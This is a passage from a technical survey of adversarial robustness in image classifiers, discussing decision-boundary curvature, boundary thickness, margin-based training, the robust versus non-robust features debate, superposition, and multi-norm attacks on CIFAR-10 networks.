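These percentages appear to be the share of the 100 images that survived, multiplied by the network's clean accuracy. If so, 79.9% corresponds to 88 images and 2.7% to three. The typical distance to the boundary was a little over 0.1 after standard training and between 0.5 and 1 after adversarial training. This large gain extends somewhat beyond the training budget but almost disappears at four times the budget.

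For the standard network, a change of 0.5 along any of the first ten directions altered the prediction for every image. The search found 50 such directions for all 100 images. If the boundaries with the nine other classes were flat, an exact search could find at most nine perpendicular directions, one per class. The search was inexact, but finding 50 still suggests that the boundaries bend, even after adversarial training.

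Paiton and colleagues also measured the distance to the decision boundary along 100 random mixtures of the directions they had found. The distance grew smoothly and slowly as they added directions, and it varied less in the adversarially trained network. They could use only the mixtures that reached the boundary at valid pixel values, in some cases as few as 40% for the standard network and 60% for the adversarially trained one.

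They conclude that adversarial examples are neither isolated pockets nor the result of sharp spikes in the boundary, and their measurements support this, at least for these images. The evidence on whether the boundary is tilted or dented is less direct, because the experiment didn't record where the boundary lay relative to the sheet of natural images. A single tilted plane cannot explain 50 perpendicular directions, but a tilted boundary that also bends might.

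### Where adversarial training flattens the boundary

Paiton and colleagues measured curvature for 50 of the images, at the boundary points in the first ten directions. They trained versions of the networks with a smooth activation function, because ReLU networks consist of flat pieces joined at sharp edges.

*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) had already computed the principal curvatures of class boundaries, but Paiton and colleagues argue that several published curvature formulas were incorrect. One omitted a division by the slope of the score difference, so doubling all the scores would double the measured curvature without moving the boundary.

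Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures. The mean curvature near images tended to be negative in the standard network, so on average the error regions bulged towards the image. Adversarial training moved the curvatures closer to zero. This flattening was greater near images than on the boundary between two test images, and greater in the directions the search had found than in random ones.

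Adversarial training therefore seems to flatten the boundary most in the places and directions where attacks occur. This fits the view that the training has local effects. But the images came from the test set, so the flattening extended to new inputs.

The study is small. It used two architectures and one training run per CIFAR-10 network, and it measured curvature around only ten images for the larger architecture. It also tested only correctly classified images, although Mickisch and colleagues had found that misclassified images were closest to the boundary. The MNIST results were similar across five training runs, but the search found fewer than 30 directions for most digits.

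### Neighbouring classes

The same search shows which wrong classes lie near an image. Paiton and colleagues summarised the mix of classes by its entropy, which is zero if every direction leads to the same class and highest if all nine wrong classes are equally common. In the smaller architecture, adversarial training raised the entropy for all ten categories except birds and ships, and the average rose from 1.52 to 1.70. In the larger architecture, entropy rose for six categories and the average rose from 1.59 to 1.66.

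They interpret this as a loss of semantic order, meaning that after adversarial training the classes near an image are less likely to be the ones that resemble it. The evidence is fairly weak. Entropy measures how evenly the classes are mixed, but not how similar they are to the original. Entropy for cats rose from 1.56 to 1.97 in the smaller architecture, one of the largest increases, but fell in the larger one. And because the boundary is further away after adversarial training, the search covers a wider neighbourhood, which could by itself bring in more classes.

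The altered images also seem to have become more meaningful. The search added wheel-like shapes to a boat to make the adversarially trained network mistake it for a car. One ship with an ℓ2 change of 1.12 could pass for a car at first glance, while a horse with a change of 1.2 was still clearly a horse. Similar ℓ2 distances can therefore be harmless for one image and close to a real change of class for another.

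### Flattening the loss without adversarial training

A flatter boundary might make a network robust, or it might only be a side effect of adversarial training. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) tried to settle this by directly reducing the curvature of the loss, which is easier to compute than that of the boundary. The two are related but not the same, since multiplying all the class scores by a constant changes the curvature of the loss but leaves the boundary in place.

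Suppose the loss must rise by c before the prediction changes. Let g be the slope of the loss at the image and ν its largest curvature. If the steepest direction is also the most curved, a step of length r raises the loss by about gr + νr²/2. The step that reaches the boundary is then

r = (g/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1 )

With g = 1 and c = 0.5, the boundary is 0.5 away when the curvature is near zero, 0.33 away when it is 3, and 0.17 away when it is 24. If the steepest and most curved directions differ, the formula gives a lower bound on the distance, provided the quadratic approximation holds.

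Lower curvature improves robustness only when the slope of the loss and the rise in loss required for misclassification stay the same. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifiers and the classifier with the tilted boundary above have flat boundaries but are fragile, because their scores change too quickly with the input.

To reduce curvature, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalised the difference between the gradient of the loss at an image and the gradient a short step away, in the direction the fast gradient sign method would choose. They took networks that had already had standard training and trained them with this penalty, called CURE, for 20 more passes through CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy on unmodified images and under a 20-round PGD attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

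| Network and measure | Standard training | Curvature penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean accuracy | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, robust accuracy | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, clean accuracy | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, robust accuracy | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

The penalty achieved 83% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training on the smaller network and 90% on the larger one. On photographs of house numbers, it reached 28.4% robust accuracy, compared with 33% for adversarial training. Gradient masking does not seem to explain these results. A 100-step PGD attack lowered the larger network's robust accuracy only to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack was less successful than PGD. But these tests predate AutoAttack, so the true figures may be lower.

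Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that lower curvature makes adversarially trained networks robust. Their experiment makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, because the curvature penalty may also have reduced the slope of the loss, which would by itself move the boundary further from the inputs. They suggest that the shortfall in robustness comes either from effects that a quadratic approximation misses or from poorly tuned settings.

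The penalty also lowered clean accuracy by 11 to 14 points, although the networks never trained on the loss at an adversarial example. Fitting adversarial examples therefore can't be the only reason robust training lowers clean accuracy. Making the network respond more smoothly around its training images seems to lower it too.

Later work also links low curvature to robustness. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that activation functions with low curvature largely prevented robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on test data while still rising on training data. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) derives an upper bound on a network's curvature that training can penalise directly.

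### Boundary thickness

Yang and colleagues proposed a measure called boundary thickness that also accounts for the network's confidence. They draw a straight line from an image to an adversarial version of it and track the gap between the probabilities the network gives to the original class and the wrong one. Boundary thickness is the average length of the part of the line where this gap lies between two chosen values. In their main experiments the values were 0 and 0.75, so the network's confidence fades gradually across a thick boundary.

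For a linear classifier with two classes and weights w, a probability gap of 0.75 corresponds to a score of ln 7, or 1.95, so the thickness is 1.95/‖w‖. With w = (3, 4), it is 0.39. Doubling the weights halves the thickness to 0.19 but leaves every input-space margin unchanged. If we instead measure thickness over all probability gaps from 0 to 1, and end the line at the nearest boundary point, it equals the ordinary margin.

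To compare thickness with margin, Yang and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They changed one setting at a time: the learning rate, two kinds of weight penalty, the stopping time, or cutout, which blanks out part of each training image. They kept only settings with at least 90% clean accuracy on the training data.

Networks with thicker boundaries had higher robust accuracy on test data and a smaller robust generalisation gap, which is robust accuracy on training data minus that on test data. The average margin did not distinguish the more robust networks from the less robust ones. The smallest margin was even less useful, because every network had some images almost on the boundary.

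This comparison may be somewhat biased against the margin, because Yang and colleagues estimated it along the direction of an attack, which may not be the shortest path to a deep network's boundary. Thickness also depends on the scale of the scores, as the linear example shows, and weight penalties tend to reduce that scale. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect overconfidence in overfitted networks rather than the position or shape of their boundaries.

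A thick boundary is not enough for robustness. Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images with blended labels, produced thicker boundaries than standard training on CIFAR-10, but its robust accuracy at 8/255 was only 2.0%. Yang and colleagues' variant, which also blends images with pure noise, made the boundary even thicker and raised robust accuracy to 11.7%, far below what adversarial training achieves.

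### Excess margin

Once an image's margin exceeds the budget, extra distance doesn't improve robust accuracy at that budget, and it may do harm by shrinking the margins of images from other classes. Suppose a cat and a dog are 20/255 apart and the budget is 8/255. On the line between them, a boundary 8/255 to 12/255 from the cat leaves both images enough room. If the boundary is 15/255 from the cat, it is only 5/255 from the dog, so the dog is vulnerable. At 21/255, the network misclassifies the dog even without an attack.

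Margins after adversarial training seem uneven in this way. The percentages reported by Paiton and colleagues imply that their search found an error within the training budget of 0.5 for 28 of the 100 images, and none within twice that budget for 40 others. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, calculated how fast the boundary moves relative to individual images. They found that adversarial training moves it away from some vulnerable images and closer to others, and proposed a method that widens the smallest margins first.

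*Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off* (Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2022) argues that adversarial training widens margins more than necessary along certain adversarial directions, and that this lowers clean accuracy. Its remedy, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), adds deliberately mislabelled images to the training data. As *HALO* (2025) explains, if the attack on an image x finds the change δ, HAT creates a helper image x + 2δ, twice as far from x as the attacked image. Its label is whatever a standard network predicts for x + δ, which is usually the wrong class. Training on the helper image discourages the network from extending the original class that far.

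*Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* gives each image its own budget instead. In its experiments, the budget was 5/255 for images close to the boundary, 10/255 for those at a medium distance and 15/255 for those far away, while misclassified images were not attacked. The table compares the methods under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. It includes TRADES, a variant of adversarial training with separate loss terms for clean accuracy and robustness.

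| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | House numbers, clean | House numbers, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 47.7% | 92.5% | 50.1% |
| TRADES | 81.6% | 48.3% | 91.3% | 53.4% |
| HAT | 86.0% | 47.3% | 92.9% | 51.1% |
| Moderate-margin training | 85.3% | 48.5% | 93.5% | 52.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the two methods that target excess margin recovered about two points of clean accuracy with little change in robustness. A ResNet-18 reaches about 95% after standard training, so this is roughly a fifth of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) later reported a similar benefit for HAT on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy was 59.2%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary adversarial training, and robust accuracy was 23.4%, compared with 21.8%.

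It is less clear that smaller margins caused these gains. Moderate-margin training also uses a different loss and a second network as a teacher, both of which affected its results. Raising the budget for the images closest to the boundary from 5/255 to 7/255 lowered clean accuracy by only half a point. Counting more images as close to the boundary raised clean accuracy by 2.4 points but lowered robust accuracy by 3.5.

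The measured margins only partly fit the excess-margin account. As it predicts, TRADES had the most images with large margins and lower clean accuracy than ordinary adversarial training. But moderate-margin training had higher clean accuracy than ordinary adversarial training, even though it also produced more large margins and fewer small ones. Its advantage therefore seems to come from distributing margin better across images rather than from having less margin overall.

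## Experiments on the features that training keeps or drops

After adversarial training, a network responds less to some patterns in an image, but we can't tell from distances to the decision boundary whether those patterns were useful. To find out, researchers have built training sets that contain only some patterns and trained new networks on them.

Much of this work tests a hypothesis about why adversarial examples exist. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that attacks exploit patterns that predict the class in both training and new images, but that a small change to the image can reverse. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favour ears and tails over a faint texture that predicts the class equally well. If this hypothesis is right, adversarial training makes a network robust partly by making it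 ignore some patterns that help it classify images.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its average square is 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they distinguish three properties:

- **Useful.** The average of y·f(x) is at least ρ, for some ρ above zero.
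- **Robustly useful.** The average of y·f(x + δ) is at least γ, for some γ above zero, even when an attacker picks the worst permitted change δ for every input.
- **Useful but non-robust.** The feature is useful, but under attack the average falls below zero, so the feature points to the wrong class.

The earlier example of two overlapping normal distributions contains one robust and one non-robust feature. The first coordinate has mean 1 and variance 1, which gives it a usefulness of 0.71 after scaling. An ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.54 lowers this to 0.33, so the feature is robust. The second coordinate has mean 0.2 and variance 0.01. Its usefulness is higher, at 0.89, but the same attack lowers it to −1.5, so the feature is not robust.

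The definition of a useful, non-robust feature is broader than the idea behind it. The sum of a robust, useful pattern and a useless one that is easy to change can also meet the definition. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that their experiments rule out such mixtures as an explanation.

### Images rebuilt from a network's features

Their first experiment tried to remove non-robust features from CIFAR-10:

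1. Adversarially train a network with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
2. For each training image, record the activity of the last hidden layer. These numbers are the features that the network combines into class scores.
3. Take another training image at random, whatever its class, and adjust its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps until it produces nearly the same activity.
4. Give the adjusted image the label of the image from step 2.

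Patterns that the robust network ignores should stay roughly as they were in the random starting image, so they should be unrelated to the label. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the images using a standard network. They then used standard training to train new networks on each set of rebuilt images and tested them on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
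|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, images rebuilt from the standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The network trained on images rebuilt from the robust network withstood some attacks, even though its training included none. Changing only the data can therefore make a network more robust. The result also held when the new network had a different architecture from the robust one, so the images did not simply encode the robust network's weights.

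However, most of the robustness was lost. Ilyas and colleagues attribute part of the loss to the difference between rebuilt and ordinary images. At a budget of 0.25, robust accuracy was 62.5% on rebuilt test images and 48.3% on ordinary ones. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with AutoAttack and found a robust accuracy of 18.9% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, close to the original figure, and about 12% under an ℓ∞ attack of 4/255.

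Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found an even larger gap at 8/255, where robust accuracy was 61.6% after adversarial training but 2.0% after standard training on rebuilt images. They conclude that the rebuilt images still contain non-robust features. The experiment therefore shows that the data matter but doesn't cleanly separate the two kinds of feature.

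### Images labelled to match their perturbation

The second experiment asks whether non-robust features alone are enough to classify ordinary images:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a target class.
2. Run 100 rounds of PGD against a standard network, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, to make it predict the target class.
3. Label the altered image with the target class.
4. Give a new network standard training on these images, and test it on unmodified images with their true labels.

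The altered images look almost identical to the originals, so to a person most of the labels are wrong. The target class is random in one version, while in the other it is always the next class on the list, so every cat is labelled "deer" and every dog "frog". A network trained on the next-class version would classify test cats as deer if it learned the features people see, and its test accuracy would be near zero.

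| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

(Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet animals into nine broad classes, so guessing would score about 11%. On CIFAR-10 it would score 10%.)

A new network trained on the altered images recognised many real frogs, although its training images labelled "frog" looked like dogs. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in unmodified photographs of frogs. If the attack had only exploited a quirk of one network, the new network would have learned that quirk, which would not have helped it recognise real frogs.

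A control supports this reading. When Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to make the perturbations in the next-class version, the test accuracy of the network trained on the perturbed images fell to 5.8%. This second network had learned what people would see in those images, and it assigned 65.5% of test images to the next class on the list, compared with 16.2% when a standard network made the perturbations.

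The hypothesis may also explain why an attack made for one network often fools others, since networks trained on similar data should learn similar fragile patterns. Among five network designs, attacks made for the original network most often fooled those that learned most from the next-class images.

### Leaked features and attacks without features

One objection is that the perturbations may also contain faint robust features. With random target classes, an image's visible content is unrelated to its label, so even a slight shift of a robust feature towards the target class creates a correlation that a network can learn. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this by training a linear classifier on ten robust features only. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images after training on the random-target set, but only 6.8% after training on the next-class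 set, where the robust features point strongly to the wrong label and a slight shift can't reverse them. The 43.7% accuracy from the next-class set is therefore better evidence than the 63.3% from the random-target set.

Eric Wallace suggested that the new network may simply copy the old one through its mistakes. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues agreed in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), provided "copying" means learning the same features. The new network could classify real images only if those features predict real classes.

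Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful feature. His attack pushes one network towards the wrong class while keeping ten similar networks, trained from different random starting weights, on the correct class. This targets weaknesses specific to the attacked network. He then repeated the next-class experiment with both this attack and ordinary PGD.

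| Attack | Also fools a new network | New network's accuracy, true labels | New network's accuracy, next-class labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Both attacks fooled the original network over 98% of the time. But a network trained on the images from Nakkiran's attack learned only what people see in them, so these perturbations contained almost nothing that helped it classify real images.

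Nakkiran also built a dataset in which every image is nearly all black or all white, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A linear classifier can withstand ℓ∞ changes of 0.9 on this task. When Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, a change of 0.01 flipped its predictions on almost every test image. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data. Here the vulnerability came from fitting wrong labels, not from a fragile pattern in the images.

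Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so removing a network's bugs would not remove the problem.

This is a fair reply, and Nakkiran's results partly support it, since the attacks that carried no useful features were also the ones that failed to fool other networks. But his PGD results weaken the further claim that networks prefer non-robust features when both kinds are available. In the ℓ∞ version, the new network followed what people see 40.4% of the time and the perturbation 23.7% of the time.

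### How often attacks use real features

Crawford and colleagues measured how often ordinary attacks exploit real features. They compared each attacked network with four others of the same design, trained from different random starting weights. If a perturbation also changes the other four networks' predictions about as much as a real change of class would, it has probably altered a feature of the data. The researchers call the perturbation a bug if it barely affects those predictions.

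On standard networks, many successful attacks with small budgets exploited bugs, while attacks with larger budgets mostly altered features. Adversarial training protected against bugs at small budgets and made features harder to alter. On CIFAR-10, attackers needed an ℓ∞ budget of about 32/255 to alter features sufficiently, four times the usual limit. Robust training therefore seems both to remove bugs and to give up some features. Removing bugs should not reduce accuracy on new data, but giving up features may.

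The measure assumes that networks of the same design learn the same features, which may not hold for every design or dataset, but a separate test supports the distinction. Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes to perturbed images. Of the images altered by PGD, 95% still fooled the network, while 86% of those altered by Nakkiran's method returned to their correct class.

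*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) adds that robust and non-robust features can be entangled. Some non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but are part of a larger, meaningful one, while others respond to artefacts of the dataset.

### Other ways of learning

Li and colleagues questioned whether non-robust features are useful in any broad sense. They rebuilt images from standard and robust networks, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, and used them to train networks in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels. The other three used no labels, and the networks learned by matching altered copies of the same image (contrastive learning), filling in hidden patches, or removing added noise (diffusion). They then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned.

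Each score is the accuracy divided by the accuracy achieved with the original images, and the reported result is the lowest score among the four learning methods. On CIFAR-10, this was 0.79 for images with robust features and 0.31 for images with non-robust features. On Tiny ImageNet, it was 0.67 and 0.13. The non-robust Tiny ImageNet images scored 0.65 when models learned from labels, but only 0.14 when they learned through diffusion. Attacks transferred well between model architectures trained with labels, but poorly between learning methods.

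Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. This narrows the original hypothesis without refuting it, because the features still predict the classes of ordinary test images when a network learns from labels. The test also puts non-robust features at somewhat of a disadvantage, because an image rebuilt from a standard network mostly looks like its random starting image. Training without labels does little to make a network pick out the faint pattern related to the label.

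### Superposition

A more recent explanation concerns how a network stores patterns in the data, rather than the patterns themselves. A layer with 20 neurons has room for only 20 perpendicular directions, but it can represent more than 20 features if their directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition, and it works well when most features are absent from most inputs, because few of them then interfere with each other. An attacker can combine features in ways that rarely occur naturally, so that the interference adds up.

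In a toy example based on a task from *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026), each input lists the amount of evidence for five classes, A to E, and the true class is the one with the most evidence. The network must compress the five numbers into two dimensions, so it spaces the classes 72° apart around a circle. Evidence for a class adds its full amount to that class's score and 0.31 times that amount to the score of each neighbouring class, and subtracts 0.81 times that amount from the score of each of the other two.

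| | Evidence for A, B, C | Score of A | Score of B | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 1, 0.6, 0 | 1.19 | 0.91 | A |
| After the attack | 1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.94 | 1.00 | B |

The attacker has added a little evidence for C, and the prediction has changed from A, which is still the true class, to B. If each class had its own dimension, the extra evidence for C would not have changed the scores of A and B.

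In models of this kind, Stevinson and colleagues could calculate the best attack from the arrangement of the directions. PGD found attacks very similar to the calculated ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When the researchers gave the network as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Because they changed the number of dimensions directly, this is causal evidence that superposition can create adversarial examples, at least in a small linear model.

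They also varied how strongly features were correlated in the training data. When the features were unrelated, networks arranged their feature directions differently in each run, and only 5% of attacks transferred between networks. Strong correlations made the arrangements nearly identical, and 98% of attacks transferred. This may explain why shared features and transfer are linked, as Ilyas and colleagues observed.

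The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the final step of vision transformers and compared each attack's effect on the class scores with the effect predicted from the overlaps between class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. The experiment varied the layer's width but measured the pattern of the attack, not how easily it succeeded. The low correlation at ten dimensions suggests that overlap between class directions explains little about attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, though interference between features in earlier layers could still matter. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

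### How adversarial training affects superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the relationship between superposition and adversarial robustness in both directions. They trained a toy model to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. The model stores more features when each is absent from most inputs, so they could control superposition by changing how often features appeared.

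More superposition generally made the model more vulnerable, but vulnerability dropped when the model arranged its features in opposite pairs. The intervention was indirect, because it also changed the test inputs.

They then tested how adversarial training affects superposition. The training reduced the number of features stored per dimension, and in one comparison the standard model had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one. Robust models were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so the amount of superposition does not fully explain their robustness.

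Nobody can yet measure superposition directly in real networks. Gorton and Lewis took ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet with different ℓ2 budgets and trained a sparse autoencoder on each. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a few directions at a time, and it should do worse when more features overlap. The autoencoders rebuilt the activity of the more robust networks more accurately, which suggests less superposition. Adversarial training caused the difference in reconstruction, but reconstruction is only a proxy for superposition, since activity that is simpler for some other reason could also be easier to rebuild.

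They also found that PGD raised the average number of active features in the network's last stage from 126 to 351. This fits their account, but it is only a correlation. An autoencoder might use more directions simply because attacked images produce unusual activity.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same toy model to test which features adversarial training removes. He made 30 of the 100 features strong by multiplying their values by 6, made the other 70 weak by multiplying theirs by 0.2, and treated the weak ones as non-robust. After adversarial training, the model had dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels he tested, while the standard model dropped none at two of those levels.

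This controlled intervention has a clear result, but the set-up makes that result likely. The attack budget was a tenth of the average input's length, or about 0.9 or more. No weak feature can exceed 0.2, so the attacker could easily erase or fake one. Elimadi also chose sparsity levels at which adversarially trained models consistently dropped more features. The model reconstructs its inputs and has no classes, so the experiment can't show whether the dropped features would have helped to classify new data.

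### Features shared between classes

Adversarial training can also drop features that help against attacks. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) studied features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and lorries. Wheels distinguish cars and lorries from cats and birds, but not from each other.

For each class, Wei and colleagues calculated how much each feature in the last hidden layer contributed to the class score on attacked test images. They compared these contributions between classes and added up the positive similarities. A higher total means the network relies more on features shared between classes.

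On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the total was 16.7 after 10 passes through the training data and rose to 25.6 at the 108th pass, when robust accuracy peaked at 47.8%. By the 200th pass, the total had fallen to 9.0 and robust accuracy to 42.5%, a case of robust overfitting. The decline also appeared on other datasets, with ℓ2 attacks and in a vision transformer. With a budget of 2/255, where there was little robust overfitting, the total hardly changed between the best and last passes.

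Wei and colleagues suggest that the labels cause this decline. A training label marks a picture as entirely a car, so any score that the wheels add to "lorry" counts as an error. Early in training, wheels help reduce the loss because they rule out most other classes. Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying on features found only in cars, such as roof shape, instead of wheels.

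They proved that this can happen in a linear model with three classes. Each class has one feature of its own and shares another with each of the other classes. Above a certain perturbation budget, adversarial training gives the shared features no weight, even though giving them some weight would improve robust accuracy on new inputs. Labels that assign some probability to other classes raise this threshold.

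The evidence from real networks is correlational. Wei and colleagues compared stages of training, and memorising the training images could cause a network to lose both shared features and robustness. Training on a teacher network's softer labels kept the total for shared features steady and reduced robust overfitting, as their account predicts, but it also changed other things about training. A more direct test would make a network keep its shared features and change nothing else.

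### What dropping a feature does to the boundary

When a linear classifier drops a feature, it sets that feature's weight to zero. The boundary then runs parallel to the feature's axis, and no change along that axis can alter the prediction. A deep network can also become insensitive to a feature, as the CIFAR-10 network did when it lost its high-frequency boundaries.

Ilyas and colleagues give an example in which robust training drops a predictive feature without reducing accuracy. Two coordinates each predict the class, and standard training produces a classifier that uses both, which leaves the boundary close to the data. Robust training produces a classifier that uses only one, which is enough for perfect accuracy and perfect robustness.

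When the classes overlap, dropping a feature can reduce accuracy. For two normal distributions, Ilyas and colleagues proved that robust training learns the correct means but overestimates the variances. For small budgets, a feature with true variance s gets the variance

s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4)

where 1/λ grows with the budget. If 1/λ is 0.1, a variance of 1 becomes 1.19, while a variance of 0.01 becomes 0.14. As in Kumano's formula, this takes the most weight from the features that vary least. In the example with means of 1 and 0.2, the second coordinate's weight falls from 20 times the first to 1.7 times.

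Whether this helps depends on the new data. The table gives error rates on unmodified inputs for two classifiers from the earlier example: the best one under attack, with weights (0.5, 0.198), and the best one without an attack, with weights (1, 20). Only the second coordinate's relation to the class changes.

| Second coordinate in the new data | Best without attack | Best under attack |
|---|---|---|
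| Predicts the class as before | 1.3% | 14% |
| Is unrelated to the class | 33% | 16% |
| Predicts the opposite class | 91% | 18% |

If the second coordinate still predicts the class, relying on it less lowers accuracy on unmodified inputs. If it predicts the opposite class for some new inputs and works as before for the rest, the robust classifier makes fewer errors overall only when more than about 15% of the inputs are reversed.

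## Attacks of a kind the model was not trained against

If adversarial training moves a network's failures elsewhere, the robust network should do worse than an undefended one against some other kind of attack. If it does about the same, the training just protects against a narrow range of attacks.

### How far each budget reaches

Besides ℓ2 and ℓ∞, researchers often use the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. An attacker can change a few pixels a lot under an ℓ1 budget, or every pixel a little under an ℓ∞ budget. The table shows what three common budgets allow on an image of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1.

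| Budget | Largest change to one number | Largest equal change to all 3,072 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, 12 | 1 (the full range) | 0.004 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.009 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

Mathematicians call the set of changes within a budget a ball, although the ℓ∞ ball is a cube and the ℓ1 ball has a sharp point on every axis. None of these three balls contains another. If a network withstands every ℓ∞ change up to 0.031, it must also withstand every ℓ2 change up to 0.031, because no single coordinate can change by more than the ℓ2 length of the whole change. But 0.031 is only a sixteenth of the ℓ2 budget, and the network may still fail on longer changes. Volume is a poor guide to which changes a ball leaves out, since the ℓ∞ cube has more than 10^690 times the volume of the ℓ2 ball, yet the ℓ2 ball extends 16 times as far along every axis.

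A linear classifier shows why robustness in one norm can conflict with robustness in another. An input's ℓ∞ distance to the boundary is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, and its ℓ1 distance is the score divided by the largest absolute weight. If a classifier relies on a single coordinate with value 0.5 and weight 1, both distances are 0.5, so it withstands the ℓ∞ attack but not the ℓ1 attack. If it instead adds up 3,000 coordinates with value 0.01 each, the score is 30, the ℓ1 distance is 30 and the ℓ∞ distance is 0.01, so it withstands only the ℓ1 attack. The two-point example, in which ℓ∞ training widened one margin and narrowed another, is a milder case of the same conflict.

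### A dataset on which no classifier can resist both

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that this conflict arises in a model where the class is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the class with probability p and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of η times the class, where η shrinks like 1/√d. One attack can change the input by up to 2η in the ℓ∞ norm, and the other by up to 2 in the ℓ1 norm. Every classifier's error rates under the two attacks average at least 50%, so none does better than a classifier that always gives the same answer.

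In the proof, the ℓ∞ attacker shifts every weak feature by 2η, so that together they look like those of the other class. The ℓ1 attacker flips the strong feature and leaves the rest unchanged. An input from class +1 after the ℓ∞ attack has the same distribution as an input from class −1 after the ℓ1 attack, so a classifier that labels one correctly mislabels the other.

With 10,000 weak features, η = 0.02 and p = 95%, a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time under the ℓ∞ attack and never under the ℓ1 attack. A classifier that adds up the weak features is right 2.3% of the time under the ℓ∞ attack and 97.6% of the time under the ℓ1 attack.

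A second theorem gives almost the same result for ℓ∞ changes combined with small image rotations and shifts. Both theorems concern an artificial dataset whose strong and weak features are vulnerable to different attacks, and Tramèr and Boneh say such results need not carry over to real data.

### What happened to real networks

In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255, ℓ1 perturbations of up to 7.84, or both. For training on both, they used either the average loss over the two attacks or the higher of the two losses for each image. The last column gives the share of 1,000 test images that each network classified correctly under both attacks.

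| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ1 attack | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
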